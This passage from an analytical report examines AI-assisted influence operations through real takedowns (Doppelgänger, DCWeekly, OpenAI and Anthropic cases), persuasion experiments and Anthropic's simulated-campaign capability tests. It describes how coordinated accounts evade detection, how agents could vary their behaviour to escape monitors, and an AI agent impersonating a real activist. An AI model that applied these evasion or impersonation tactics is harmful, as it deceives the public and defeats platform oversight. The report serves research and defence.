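The simulation leaves out subscribers, views, reactions, pictures and video. Its channels have no memory beyond the last six hours of their feeds, and the campaigns do not adapt when a detector finds them. The simulation therefore cannot show whether a campaign would reach real people or how long it would last on a platform that was trying to remove it.

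### Doppelgänger's posts without words

Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for imitating the websites of real news outlets, ran a large campaign on X in October 2026 in which most posts added no new text. According to Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), more than 50 fake personas posted once each in three synchronised waves between October 7 and 9. They posed as Israelis and French voters and wrote about elections in the United States, Israel and France. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted these posts, without adding text, in replies to popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Alethea estimates that these accounts produced at least 150,000 quote-posts.

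Each persona's post was quoted up to 3,000 times. Distinct-1 cannot be calculated for the text added in these quotations, because it would be zero words divided by zero words. If the quoted text counts, the score is close to zero. A model's capacity for varied writing contributed nothing to this part of the operation. The personas' own posts needed different wording, but one person could probably write 50 short posts in a day.

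The quote-posts contained no text, which helped them avoid monitoring tools that search for keywords, but the accounts' behaviour was much more distinctive. More than 99% of the amplifying accounts that Alethea identified had default profile pictures and names in the same format, and all of those it sampled were created within the same 8.5-hour period on October 5. Together the accounts posted about 80 times a minute, though an individual account posted only about once every 15 minutes. A coordination network based on shared reposts would probably have connected them quickly.

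By October 10, X had suspended enough of the accounts that only about 38,000 quote-posts were still visible. The original posts attracted little authentic engagement. The fake news sites had been ready for 17 months, and Alethea considers the infrastructure a greater risk than any one post because the operator can reuse it.

### Coordination among AI agents

An operator might eventually leave the coordination to AI agents, models that choose and carry out actions themselves. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on an imitation of X. Ten agents tried to promote a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 others whose profiles were based on real Twitter users. All 50 ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

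In one version, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, they also reviewed their results and agreed on a strategy every five rounds. The researchers ran each version three times.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
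| Share of possible connections within the team | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of posts in meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were had nearly as much effect on most measures as letting them plan together. Orlando and colleagues present this as coordination that emerged without guidance, but according to their appendix, the agents who knew their teammates were also explicitly instructed to coordinate. Some of the effect may just come from following that instruction.

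Better organised agents should have been easier to detect. Their reposts overlapped about three times as much as those of ordinary agents, and their posts became slightly more alike. When they discussed strategy, they recommended unified messages and shared key phrases, the opposite of varied wording. In the simulation, ordinary agents reposted each campaign post 1.19 times on average when the team had a joint strategy, compared with 0.75 times when it had only a goal, but the number of comments did not change.

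### Whether agents could vary their behaviour too

Nobody asked those agents to avoid detection, and no platform suspended them for acting alike. More capable agents that faced suspension might learn to vary their timing, links and reposts as well as their words.

Some operators already vary their accounts' behaviour. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts changed the intervals between their posts and imitated the language of genuine communities. Meta reports that the people behind Doppelgänger responded to years of enforcement by adding smaller campaigns with different tactics. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* points out that people can identify AI-written text only slightly better than chance, so if agents also varied their behaviour, investigators would have little left to examine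 in any one account. Meta has not yet seen operators deploy such agents at scale, but expects that defenders' current advantage will probably not last indefinitely.

Some overlap between accounts is difficult to remove because the operation depends on it. Accounts that exist to make a post look popular have to repost it or reply to it, and if they spread their activity over many unrelated posts, the post they are promoting gets less support. Posting less often also reduces the operation's output. Over two weeks, ten channels in the *TeleTwin* test published 560 promotional posts at four a day but only 140 at one a day. Phone numbers, devices and older accounts cost money however capable the model is. Abrupt changes in an account's behaviour may also be a signal of manipulation, as *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* proposes.

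Agents will therefore probably find it easier to disguise when they post than whom they support. An operation that spreads an argument without boosting particular accounts has less overlap to hide, and could gain more from agents that behave unpredictably. It would need agents that can plan and disguise activity across many accounts. Lexical diversity scores do not measure this ability, since a model could word every post differently and still publish them all in the same two minutes.

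## Whether varied messages persuade more people

Posts that escape detection help an operator only if they affect their readers. Three claims are easy to confuse: that a message written by a model can persuade, that many different messages persuade more than one repeated message, and that messages tailored to the reader persuade more than general ones. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but only the other two concern variety.

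### Single messages and conversations

Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024) describes an early experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3 and 8,221 people in the United States. The researchers chose six articles from covert campaigns from Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. Respondents rated their agreement with the main point of each original article, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. They rated four of these points without reading an article on the topic, and the other two after reading either the original or one of GPT-3's versions. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the real propaganda, and at least as persuasive on average when people edited the prompts and selected the best outputs. Respondents read at most one article on each topic, so the effect did not depend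 on variety.

Much larger experiments have since tested newer models, mostly in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for one side. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points on average, and GPT-4.5 by 10.5. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

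Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than messages for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) more for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. That figure is more relevant to an operation that mainly publishes posts, but it probably overstates a post's effect because the participants were paid to take part and could not scroll past the message.

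Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, with an average effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to persuade. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions. But only 62% of the claims made by the most persuasive version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

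Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared models with real campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, talking to a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The second experiment tested newer models on people who disagreed with the position the model argued for:

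| Model | Average effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The comparison with advertising does not isolate writing ability, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the models typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections. Chen and colleagues also found that instructing models to use information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. It is therefore unclear why some models persuade better than others.

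Neither experiment compared a varied campaign with a repetitive one. Chen and colleagues say that flooding social media with generated content, a separate route to persuasion, could have similar effects on a much larger scale, but they did not test this.

### Several speakers with several arguments

The psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty ran the classic experiments on this subject in the 1980s. People heard one or several speakers give one or several arguments for the same proposal. Several speakers giving different arguments persuaded people the most. Harkins and Petty attributed this to listeners paying fresh attention to each new speaker, which helps the speaker's side if the speaker has a good new argument.

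The speakers also had to seem independent. According to *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022), a 1987 experiment by Harkins and Petty found that several speakers were no more convincing than one when people learned that the speakers had not formed their opinions separately, for instance because they sat on the same committee.

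A later experiment came closer to how people encounter reworded posts. Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021), in *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, showed 344 people an imitation of Twitter. Participants rated 20 claims, such as whether narcissists are more politically engaged, from 0 to 100. For each claim, they then read four posts on one side and zero, one or four posts on the other, and rated the claim again. The four posts came from either one account or four, and made either four different arguments or one argument in slightly different words.

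The balance of posts on each side had the largest effect. People changed their minds most when nobody disagreed with the four posts and least when four other posts disagreed with them. Posts from four accounts were more persuasive than posts from one, but the number of accounts mattered about half as much as the number of posts. Four different arguments were no more persuasive than one argument reworded, and they were slightly less persuasive in a statistical model of the results.

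This does not fit well with Harkins and Petty's results. One possible reason is that people think less about a short post than about a speech, so a new argument is less likely to persuade them.

This result is evidence against treating a diversity score as a sign of persuasive power. Ransom and colleagues deliberately repeated key words and phrases in the reworded posts, so the posts with different arguments almost certainly had higher lexical and semantic diversity, yet they were no more persuasive.

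The experiment always used four posts on the main side, so it did not test whether four posts are more persuasive than one. It also included no exact copies, so it cannot show whether slightly reworded posts are more persuasive than identical ones.

### Whether readers check for independence

Readers mostly do not seem to look closely at whether the personas agree independently. If readers did, varying the posts might make them much more persuasive.

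Alister and colleagues ran three experiments with 325 people in total. In each, participants read four posts that gave essentially the same reason in different words, and the researchers varied whether the posts cited one source or four. Participants moved towards the posts' position in all three experiments. In the first two, the number of sources made no detectable difference.

In the third experiment, the writers said they had formed their opinions by reading the source. The number of sources now had a small but inconsistent effect. Four sources were more persuasive than one when the posts supported a claim, but less persuasive when they opposed it. Alister and colleagues describe clearer evidence from an earlier study, in which four posts predicted the winner of a fictitious election. Readers were more convinced when the posts cited four polling companies than when they all cited the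 same one.

*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* had 78 American adults judge 60 claims each to study how individuals differ. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus, and for most people it made no difference whether its members had used separate sources. A consensus was more persuasive on claims that were more likely to have a true answer. An operator might therefore find it less useful for changing people's values than for spreading a false report.

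These studies suggest that an operator can create a persuasive impression of agreement without much effort to make the agreement look independent. The studies were small and used a handful of posts that participants had to click on, so they are a rough guide to how people respond in a real feed.

### Repeating the same statement

Copies of one message may persuade people, because research on repetition has found that people believe repeated statements more than new ones. Psychologists call this the truth effect. Roggeveen and Johar set out two explanations in 2002. The first, which has strong support, is that a repeated statement feels familiar and people take this feeling as a sign of truth. The second is that people attribute the repetitions to different sources and so think that several people agree.

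Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012) tested the effects of repetition and the number of sources separately in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*. Participants watched a video of a crime and then read misleading eyewitness reports attributed to one witness or three. Some read the misleading claims once and others read them repeatedly. Repetition made people more likely to accept the claims, but the number of witnesses did not.

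Repetition helps weak arguments most when readers pay little attention. Careful readers notice that the argument is weak, so its familiarity persuades them less. Social media users read much political content inattentively, which is one reason to expect plain repetition to work there.

These lines of research make different predictions for an operator who rewords one argument many times instead of copying it:

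| Explanation | What makes people believe | Expected benefit of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Several speakers, several arguments | New arguments from people who seem independent | Little, because there is no new argument |
| Familiarity | Meeting the same statement again | None, and perhaps a small loss if new wording feels less familiar |
| Apparent agreement | Thinking that several people hold the view | Some, if copies would look like the work of one person |
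| Balance of posts | More posts on one side than on the other | None |

Only the explanation based on apparent agreement gives rewording a clear advantage, and only if readers would otherwise notice the copies. To notice them, a reader has to see at least two. Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 posts among a million others, and someone reads 200 posts at random. That person would see 0.2 of the operation's posts on average, and the chance of seeing two or more would be

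$$1 - e^{-0.2}(1+0.2) \approx 0.018.$$

Fewer than one reader in 50 could therefore spot a copy. That share is much higher when an operation concentrates its posts in one place, such as the replies to a politician. Rewording should matter more there than in posts scattered across a platform.

### Whether readers take the posts for human writing

Readers might also discount posts they think a machine wrote. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues tested how often this happens with 2,340 people in the UK. They used 13 models released between 2019 and 2024 to write short news articles, account biographies, posts and replies. The texts accused a member of parliament of misusing campaign funds or gave a false date for a local election.

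Each participant saw texts by one model mixed with an equal number by people, and labelled each text as human or AI-written. For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled more than half of the AI-written texts as human. They labelled 62% of the texts by Meta's Llama 3 and 59% of those by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as human, both higher than the share for texts that people had written. When a model's texts were convincing, participants also became more likely to mistake human writing for AI.

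This study is unusual because it relates a measure of word choice to readers' reactions. Williams and colleagues calculated how much the words in each text differed from those in the same model's other texts for the same request, giving rarer words more weight. When this difference was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a participant would label the text as human were 26% higher. For example, a 50% chance would become about 56%.

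That is some evidence that varied wording helps posts pass as human, but variety may not have caused the whole difference. Nobody assigned the texts' diversity at random, so the more distinctive texts may have been better in other ways. The association also appeared in only two of the three experiments, and in those two some of the texts were refusals, which are easy to recognise as AI-written and tend to resemble each other. In the other experiment, where the models wrote from a left-wing perspective and did not refuse, distance made no difference.

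The set-up also made repetition unusually easy to notice. Participants saw 15 texts by the same model at each stage and knew they were looking for AI. A person scrolling through a feed is less likely to see so many texts by one model or to be looking for AI.

All 13 models are old by now. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* reports that people identify AI-written text only slightly better than chance. If so, more lexical diversity can do little to help such text pass as human. Williams and colleagues also did not measure persuasion, which is different from passing as human.

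### An experiment on wording alone

None of these experiments varied lexical diversity alone. Ransom and colleagues changed the arguments along with the words. Alister and colleagues reworded the same reason in every condition, so they had no word-for-word copies for comparison. Williams and colleagues measured differences in wording that arose by chance and did not measure whether readers' opinions changed.

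A direct test would show all participants the same argument from the same number of accounts, with the same names, pictures and posting times. One group would see identical posts, and another would see rewordings of equal length. Researchers would first check that each rewording was as clear and convincing as the original. They would measure participants' opinions before and after, then ask whether they thought the accounts were connected. Adding groups with slight, moderate and extensive rewording would show whether persuasion keeps rising with the diversity score or levels off once the posts no longer look copied.

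Such a test would need many participants because the effect is probably small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their changes in opinion. If $\sigma$ is 20 points and the difference is one point, that is about 6,300 people per group. Halving the difference to half a point would raise the number to about 25,000. Samples of this size are expensive but possible, as Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments show.

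### Messages fitted to the reader

Goldstein and colleagues were unsure in 2023 whether tailored messages would be persuasive enough to justify the effort. The largest experiment since then suggests that tailoring makes messages only slightly more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of fitting a model's arguments to the person it was talking to. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and explanation of it. In another, they trained models on earlier conversations and personal details such as age, gender and party. In the third, a separate model used the same kind of information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 9.4-point average effect of a conversation. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

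Personal data may add little in a conversation, because even a model that knows nothing about someone can respond to what that person says. However, an earlier experiment with written messages did not find a clear benefit either. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, messages GPT-4 tailored with personal data were persuasive, but not significantly more so than its general messages.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, which overstates the agreement, given the results from Hackenburg and colleagues. It cites a much larger effect from a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher with personalisation. That figure compares a model that had personal data with human debaters who did not, so it cannot separate the effect of the data from any advantage the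 model had over people.

An operator would also usually know less about each reader than these researchers did. A public post reaches everyone who follows an account or reads a thread, so it can suit a community but not each of its members. Replies and private messages can be tailored more closely, but they reach fewer people at a time.

The experiments did not test matching the issue to the audience, which could matter more than the tailoring they did test. Participants were assigned an issue, and the model had to argue about it even if they did not care about it. An operator could instead talk to shopkeepers about the bridge toll and to parents about school closures. This requires knowing what each audience cares about, and an operator who knows that may need only one good message per audience.

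## What AI has given operators in documented campaigns

Outside an experiment, an operator also has to find readers, which takes accounts with followers or outlets willing to publish. Investigations of real campaigns show that models saved operators a lot of work, but most of the campaigns still reached few people.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020 to compare operations by how far their content spreads. OpenAI and Anthropic both use it.

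| Category | How far the content spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, who repeat it or respond to it |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence |

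The scale measures where content went, not how many people saw it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) rates an operation linked to Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, at the top of Category 3. Another operation placed articles on African news sites under the name of an invented academic, Manuel Godsin. OpenAI rates it higher, at the low end of Category 4, although its largest known Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers.

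A rating also covers the whole operation. It cannot show how much of the spread was due to a model.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly, a website run as part of a Russian operation, posed as an American news outlet. Its operator started using a language model partway through, which gives an unusually good view of what the model changed. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared 22,889 articles from before and after the change, which they dated to September 20, 2023.

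Before it used a language model, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and often replaced the source's name with its own. It then used the model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Some of the rewritten articles contained traces of this process, including a notice that GPT-3 had generated the article and that the views in it were not necessarily those of Fox News.

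Searches for passages from the new articles found no matches, so the rewording hid the copying from a simple text search. The researchers could still trace many articles to their sources, because the site published them on the same day as the originals, with the same facts, quotations and media.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. To avoid exaggerating the increase, Wack and colleagues took their baseline from the busier months before the site slowed down, which it did two months before the switch. Some of the gain may have come from choosing stories faster, since the leftover text included importance scores a model had given to possible source articles. The researchers also could not rule out that concurrent changes inside the operation contributed to the increase.

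The evidence that the site covered more topics is weaker than it looks. Wack and colleagues estimated how each article divided among 28 topics, calculated the entropy of that division, and averaged the results. They describe the later average as almost twice as high, but it rose by only about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45.

This average measures the mix of topics within each article, not the range across the site. It would be 0 if 28 articles each covered a single, different topic, but 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if every article were split equally between the same two topics, even though the site would then cover far fewer topics. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth, since the site had previously relied on a few highly partisan outlets.

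Coverage also shifted towards guns and crime. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier's average score for mentions of guns rose from 0.29 in June 2023 to 0.69 in October, and its score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Israel and Ukraine, but they could not tell whether the operator had intended them.

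The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main points. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible with articles from either period.

The operator therefore got more articles without a measurable loss of persuasiveness. The result is more impressive because the older articles came from established outlets rather than the operator's own writers. But it is not evidence that original wording made the articles more convincing.

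Most of these articles were probably background to make the site look real, so it could carry a smaller number of invented stories. One invented story, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media posts, and members of the US Congress repeated it. The study did not measure the site's audience, so it cannot show whether publishing more background articles helped such stories spread. Wack said in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) that the results apply only to this campaign, though he suspected they understate AI's effect.

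### Similar posts, very different audiences

The Rybar-linked operation, which OpenAI named "Fish Food", produced something close to a natural experiment. OpenAI reports that one user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them later appeared on six different X accounts. Their view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

The account behind the first had over 600,000 followers, and the account behind the second had 827. The first had about 700 times as many followers and 2,600 times as many views, so follower counts could explain most of the gap in views, but perhaps not all of it. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets.

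This was only one batch, and some of the tweets may have been better than others. Still, the same person, model and prompt produced all of them. A single lexical diversity score for the batch could not explain why one tweet reached thousands of times as many people as another.

Operations without popular accounts have mostly struggled to attract engagement. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes a network from China that posted on X and Bluesky both for and against US tariffs. Some of its accounts had thousands of followers, who may not have been real, but most of its X posts received few or no likes or reposts. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2 and found little authentic engagement.

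An operation that OpenAI called "High Five" posted large numbers of comments on Facebook and TikTok. None of the comments OpenAI found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none. Engagement is a less suitable test here, because the operator wanted to fill Facebook comment sections, not necessarily to start conversations. OpenAI judged that the effort to fill them had succeeded only partly, at best.

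### Getting into real publications

Operators have done better when they got someone else to publish their material. OpenAI found that one Chinese operation's social media posts about the dissident Cai Xia got minimal engagement, but it gave the articles the operation placed in Latin American media a Category 4 rating. The operator may have paid to place some of those articles.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) provides two more examples. In one, the operators of Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and write to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

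The same operation also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The comparison is useful because the operator and OpenAI's models were the same in both cases.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and co-wrote the DCWeekly paper, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians. It helped them write English that sounded authentic enough for real outlets, which he thinks would have been much harder a few years ago. The valuable ability here was fluency in a foreign language. An editor who considers one article at a time has little reason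 to care how much its wording differs from the other articles.

Once published, the articles often drew few comments or social media reactions, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

The other operation, from Russia, received OpenAI's first Category 5 rating. It mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader, Mia Clark. Local employees, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians, wrote much of its published research.

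The high rating came from a hoax that the operators described in reports they wrote with ChatGPT. They said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. After the story reached Poland, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

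In another hoax, a fake recording featured a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warning that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government publicly denied the story, Johnson reports. ChatGPT helped the operators write scripts for fake recordings, but the trick depended on choosing a claim that officials felt they had to answer. Neither this hoax nor the previous one needed hundreds of differently worded posts.

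OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and reports that those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This result is partly built into the Breakout Scale, which defines Category 4 by appearance in mainstream media. However, many of the fake accounts' posts also got minimal engagement, which is separate evidence that they were not reaching people.

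### Help with other work

Many of the operators' requests to models were for office work. The Russian operators behind the think tank used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and only a minority of their requests were for fake material. NPR notes that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

The Uncle Spam operators asked ChatGPT for logos for invented veterans' groups, advice on posting times, and code for collecting data about social media users. Other operators used it to reformat lists of accounts and polish work reports, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). A user linked to Rybar used it to edit a proposal for an on-the-ground election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project this user discussed had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

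Help with translation and programming could matter to an operation with hundreds of staff, but diversity scores do not measure it. A model that writes repetitive posts might still be excellent at both tasks.

Some operators did not even use models to reword copied articles. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong people. Rewriting them would have taken little effort, so the operators presumably did not expect anyone to check.

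### Anthropic's account of uplift

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines uplift, in its chapter on hacking, as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". It considers whether AI increased an operation's speed, scale or depth of capability. For influence operations, Anthropic describes how operators used Claude and rates the results on the Breakout Scale.

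Several of these descriptions suggest large savings in labour. Anthropic judges that people working for Russian state media produced far more with Claude than they could have alone, at a scale that would normally take a team of trained editors. Iranian state bodies used Claude to produce campaign plans and manuals that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. These are investigators' judgments rather than measurements, because nobody observed the same people doing the work without a model.

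The volume of text did not correspond closely to how far it spread:

| Operation | What Claude helped produce | Rating | Where the content appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political campaign | Tweets in batches of 50 | 1 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 | About 70 fake news sites and linked X accounts |
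| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 | Channels on several video platforms |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts, articles and posts | 4 | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets |

The Kenyan case comes closest to what a lexical diversity score is supposed to predict. The operator decided what to say and used Claude to turn it into batches of 50 posts that looked like ordinary people's opinions. Anthropic concluded that the model was mainly useful for producing posts in volume and making them appear authentic. It found no sign that the posts had reached anyone outside the network.

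The French agency also varied its websites' political positions by country and sometimes rewrote the same story from opposite sides. But it had registered all the domains within ten weeks and hosted them together, which helped investigators connect them. On one day, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

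In the Central African Republic, the operator could broadcast through Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded in 2017. Claude helped write the scripts, assess the staff and draft their contracts, but the station already had an audience. Anthropic found that operations had the widest authentic reach when state media distributed their content, and that most other material drew little or no authentic engagement.

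### An agent with a real person's identity

In one of Anthropic's cases, the AI did more than write text for people to post. Several people linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK shared an AI agent that ran on Claude. It stored its instructions in long-term memory, so it could keep producing content without someone directing each session, although a committee still approved material.

The operators had the agent impersonate a real activist on Telegram. The agent studied about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. It also sent a false news headline to more than 30 of them at once.

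This required the agent to sound consistently like one person, so a good imitation would be about as lexically diverse as the activist's own messages.

Anthropic rated the whole operation Category 2 because its public content stayed within the group's own media and amplifier accounts. The scale is not designed for private conversations, where an operator might seriously harm a few people without any content spreading. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories, which could endanger them if someone hostile obtained the profiles.

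The operators of another platform, which targeted Malaysia, used Claude to build software for running about 1,000 fake X accounts. Anthropic also rated this Category 2. The model's contribution was programming, and the accounts needed no original text to inflate views on someone else's posts.

### What companies cannot see

An AI company sees what operators do with its own models, but may miss the rest of their work. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. OpenAI reports that the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

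The user also described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on its own computers. OpenAI's refusal therefore did not stop the campaign. But the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had no more than four views each, and most of the posts on X had no engagement.

The published cases are not a representative sample. Careless operators are easier to catch, and the most successful ones may be undetected. Companies can also stop an operation before it builds an audience, as Anthropic says it did in several cases. Both factors would make operations look weaker than they are. But Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so typical misuse may achieve less than the published cases did.

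The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI wants to build data centres in the United States, and CyberScoop points out that it was therefore not neutral when it exposed foreign accounts that joined the American debate about them. However, OpenAI rated those campaigns only 1 and 2, and did not claim that they had caused Americans' opposition to the data centres.

Engagement figures can be part of the deception. The Malaysian platform's software recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, which Anthropic could not verify. The software also let users choose how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. Even a genuine view shows only that a post appeared on someone's screen. To learn whether the post changed opinions, researchers would need to survey people who saw it and similar people who did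 not.

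## Tests in which a model runs a simulated campaign

To find out what a new model could do by itself, some developers and researchers build imitation social networks and have the model run a campaign there, where no real person sees the posts. Published cases cannot provide this evidence because they cover only models that operators have already used, usually with staff directing the work.

### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

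Anthropic published its first results from such a test in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model receives a goal and tools for using simulated social media platforms, and must run the whole campaign despite moderation and opposition from other users.

The test has two scenarios. In one, the model runs a fake grassroots campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate. In the other, it looks for divisions between demographic groups and tries to inflame them with emotional messages that suit each group's culture.

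Anthropic uses helpful-only models for this test to measure ability rather than willingness. When it gave the same scenarios to the fully trained models, they generally refused from the start and completed almost none of the work.

In the first version, each scenario had 70 success criteria, and a model's score was the average share it met.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
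|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria in the voter suppression scenario and 29 in the other. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps, and outside evaluators reached similar conclusions.

Anthropic revised the test for Claude Opus 5 and used the new version again for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, the model has to run a campaign lasting several weeks in the simulation, with tools for obtaining accounts, posting and tracking results. The simulated platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post, so the model has to adapt to keep the campaign going.

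There are three difficulty levels, and the harder ones have more personas, different platforms and longer campaigns. Each model attempts each scenario eight times at each level. The published score, out of 32, is the median of the eight attempts at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
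| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 did best in both scenarios. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 ranked in a different order in each, and the half-point difference between them on voter suppression is too small to mean much. The median also doesn't show how much the eight attempts varied. An operator who could run several campaigns at once might care more about a model's best attempt than its typical one.

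These scores are not comparable with those from April, which are averages over a different set of criteria. Converting 29.5 out of 32 to a percentage would make a change in the test look like progress by the models. A newer system card, for Mythos 5.2, also covers malicious influence campaigns, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Whether the scores reward variety

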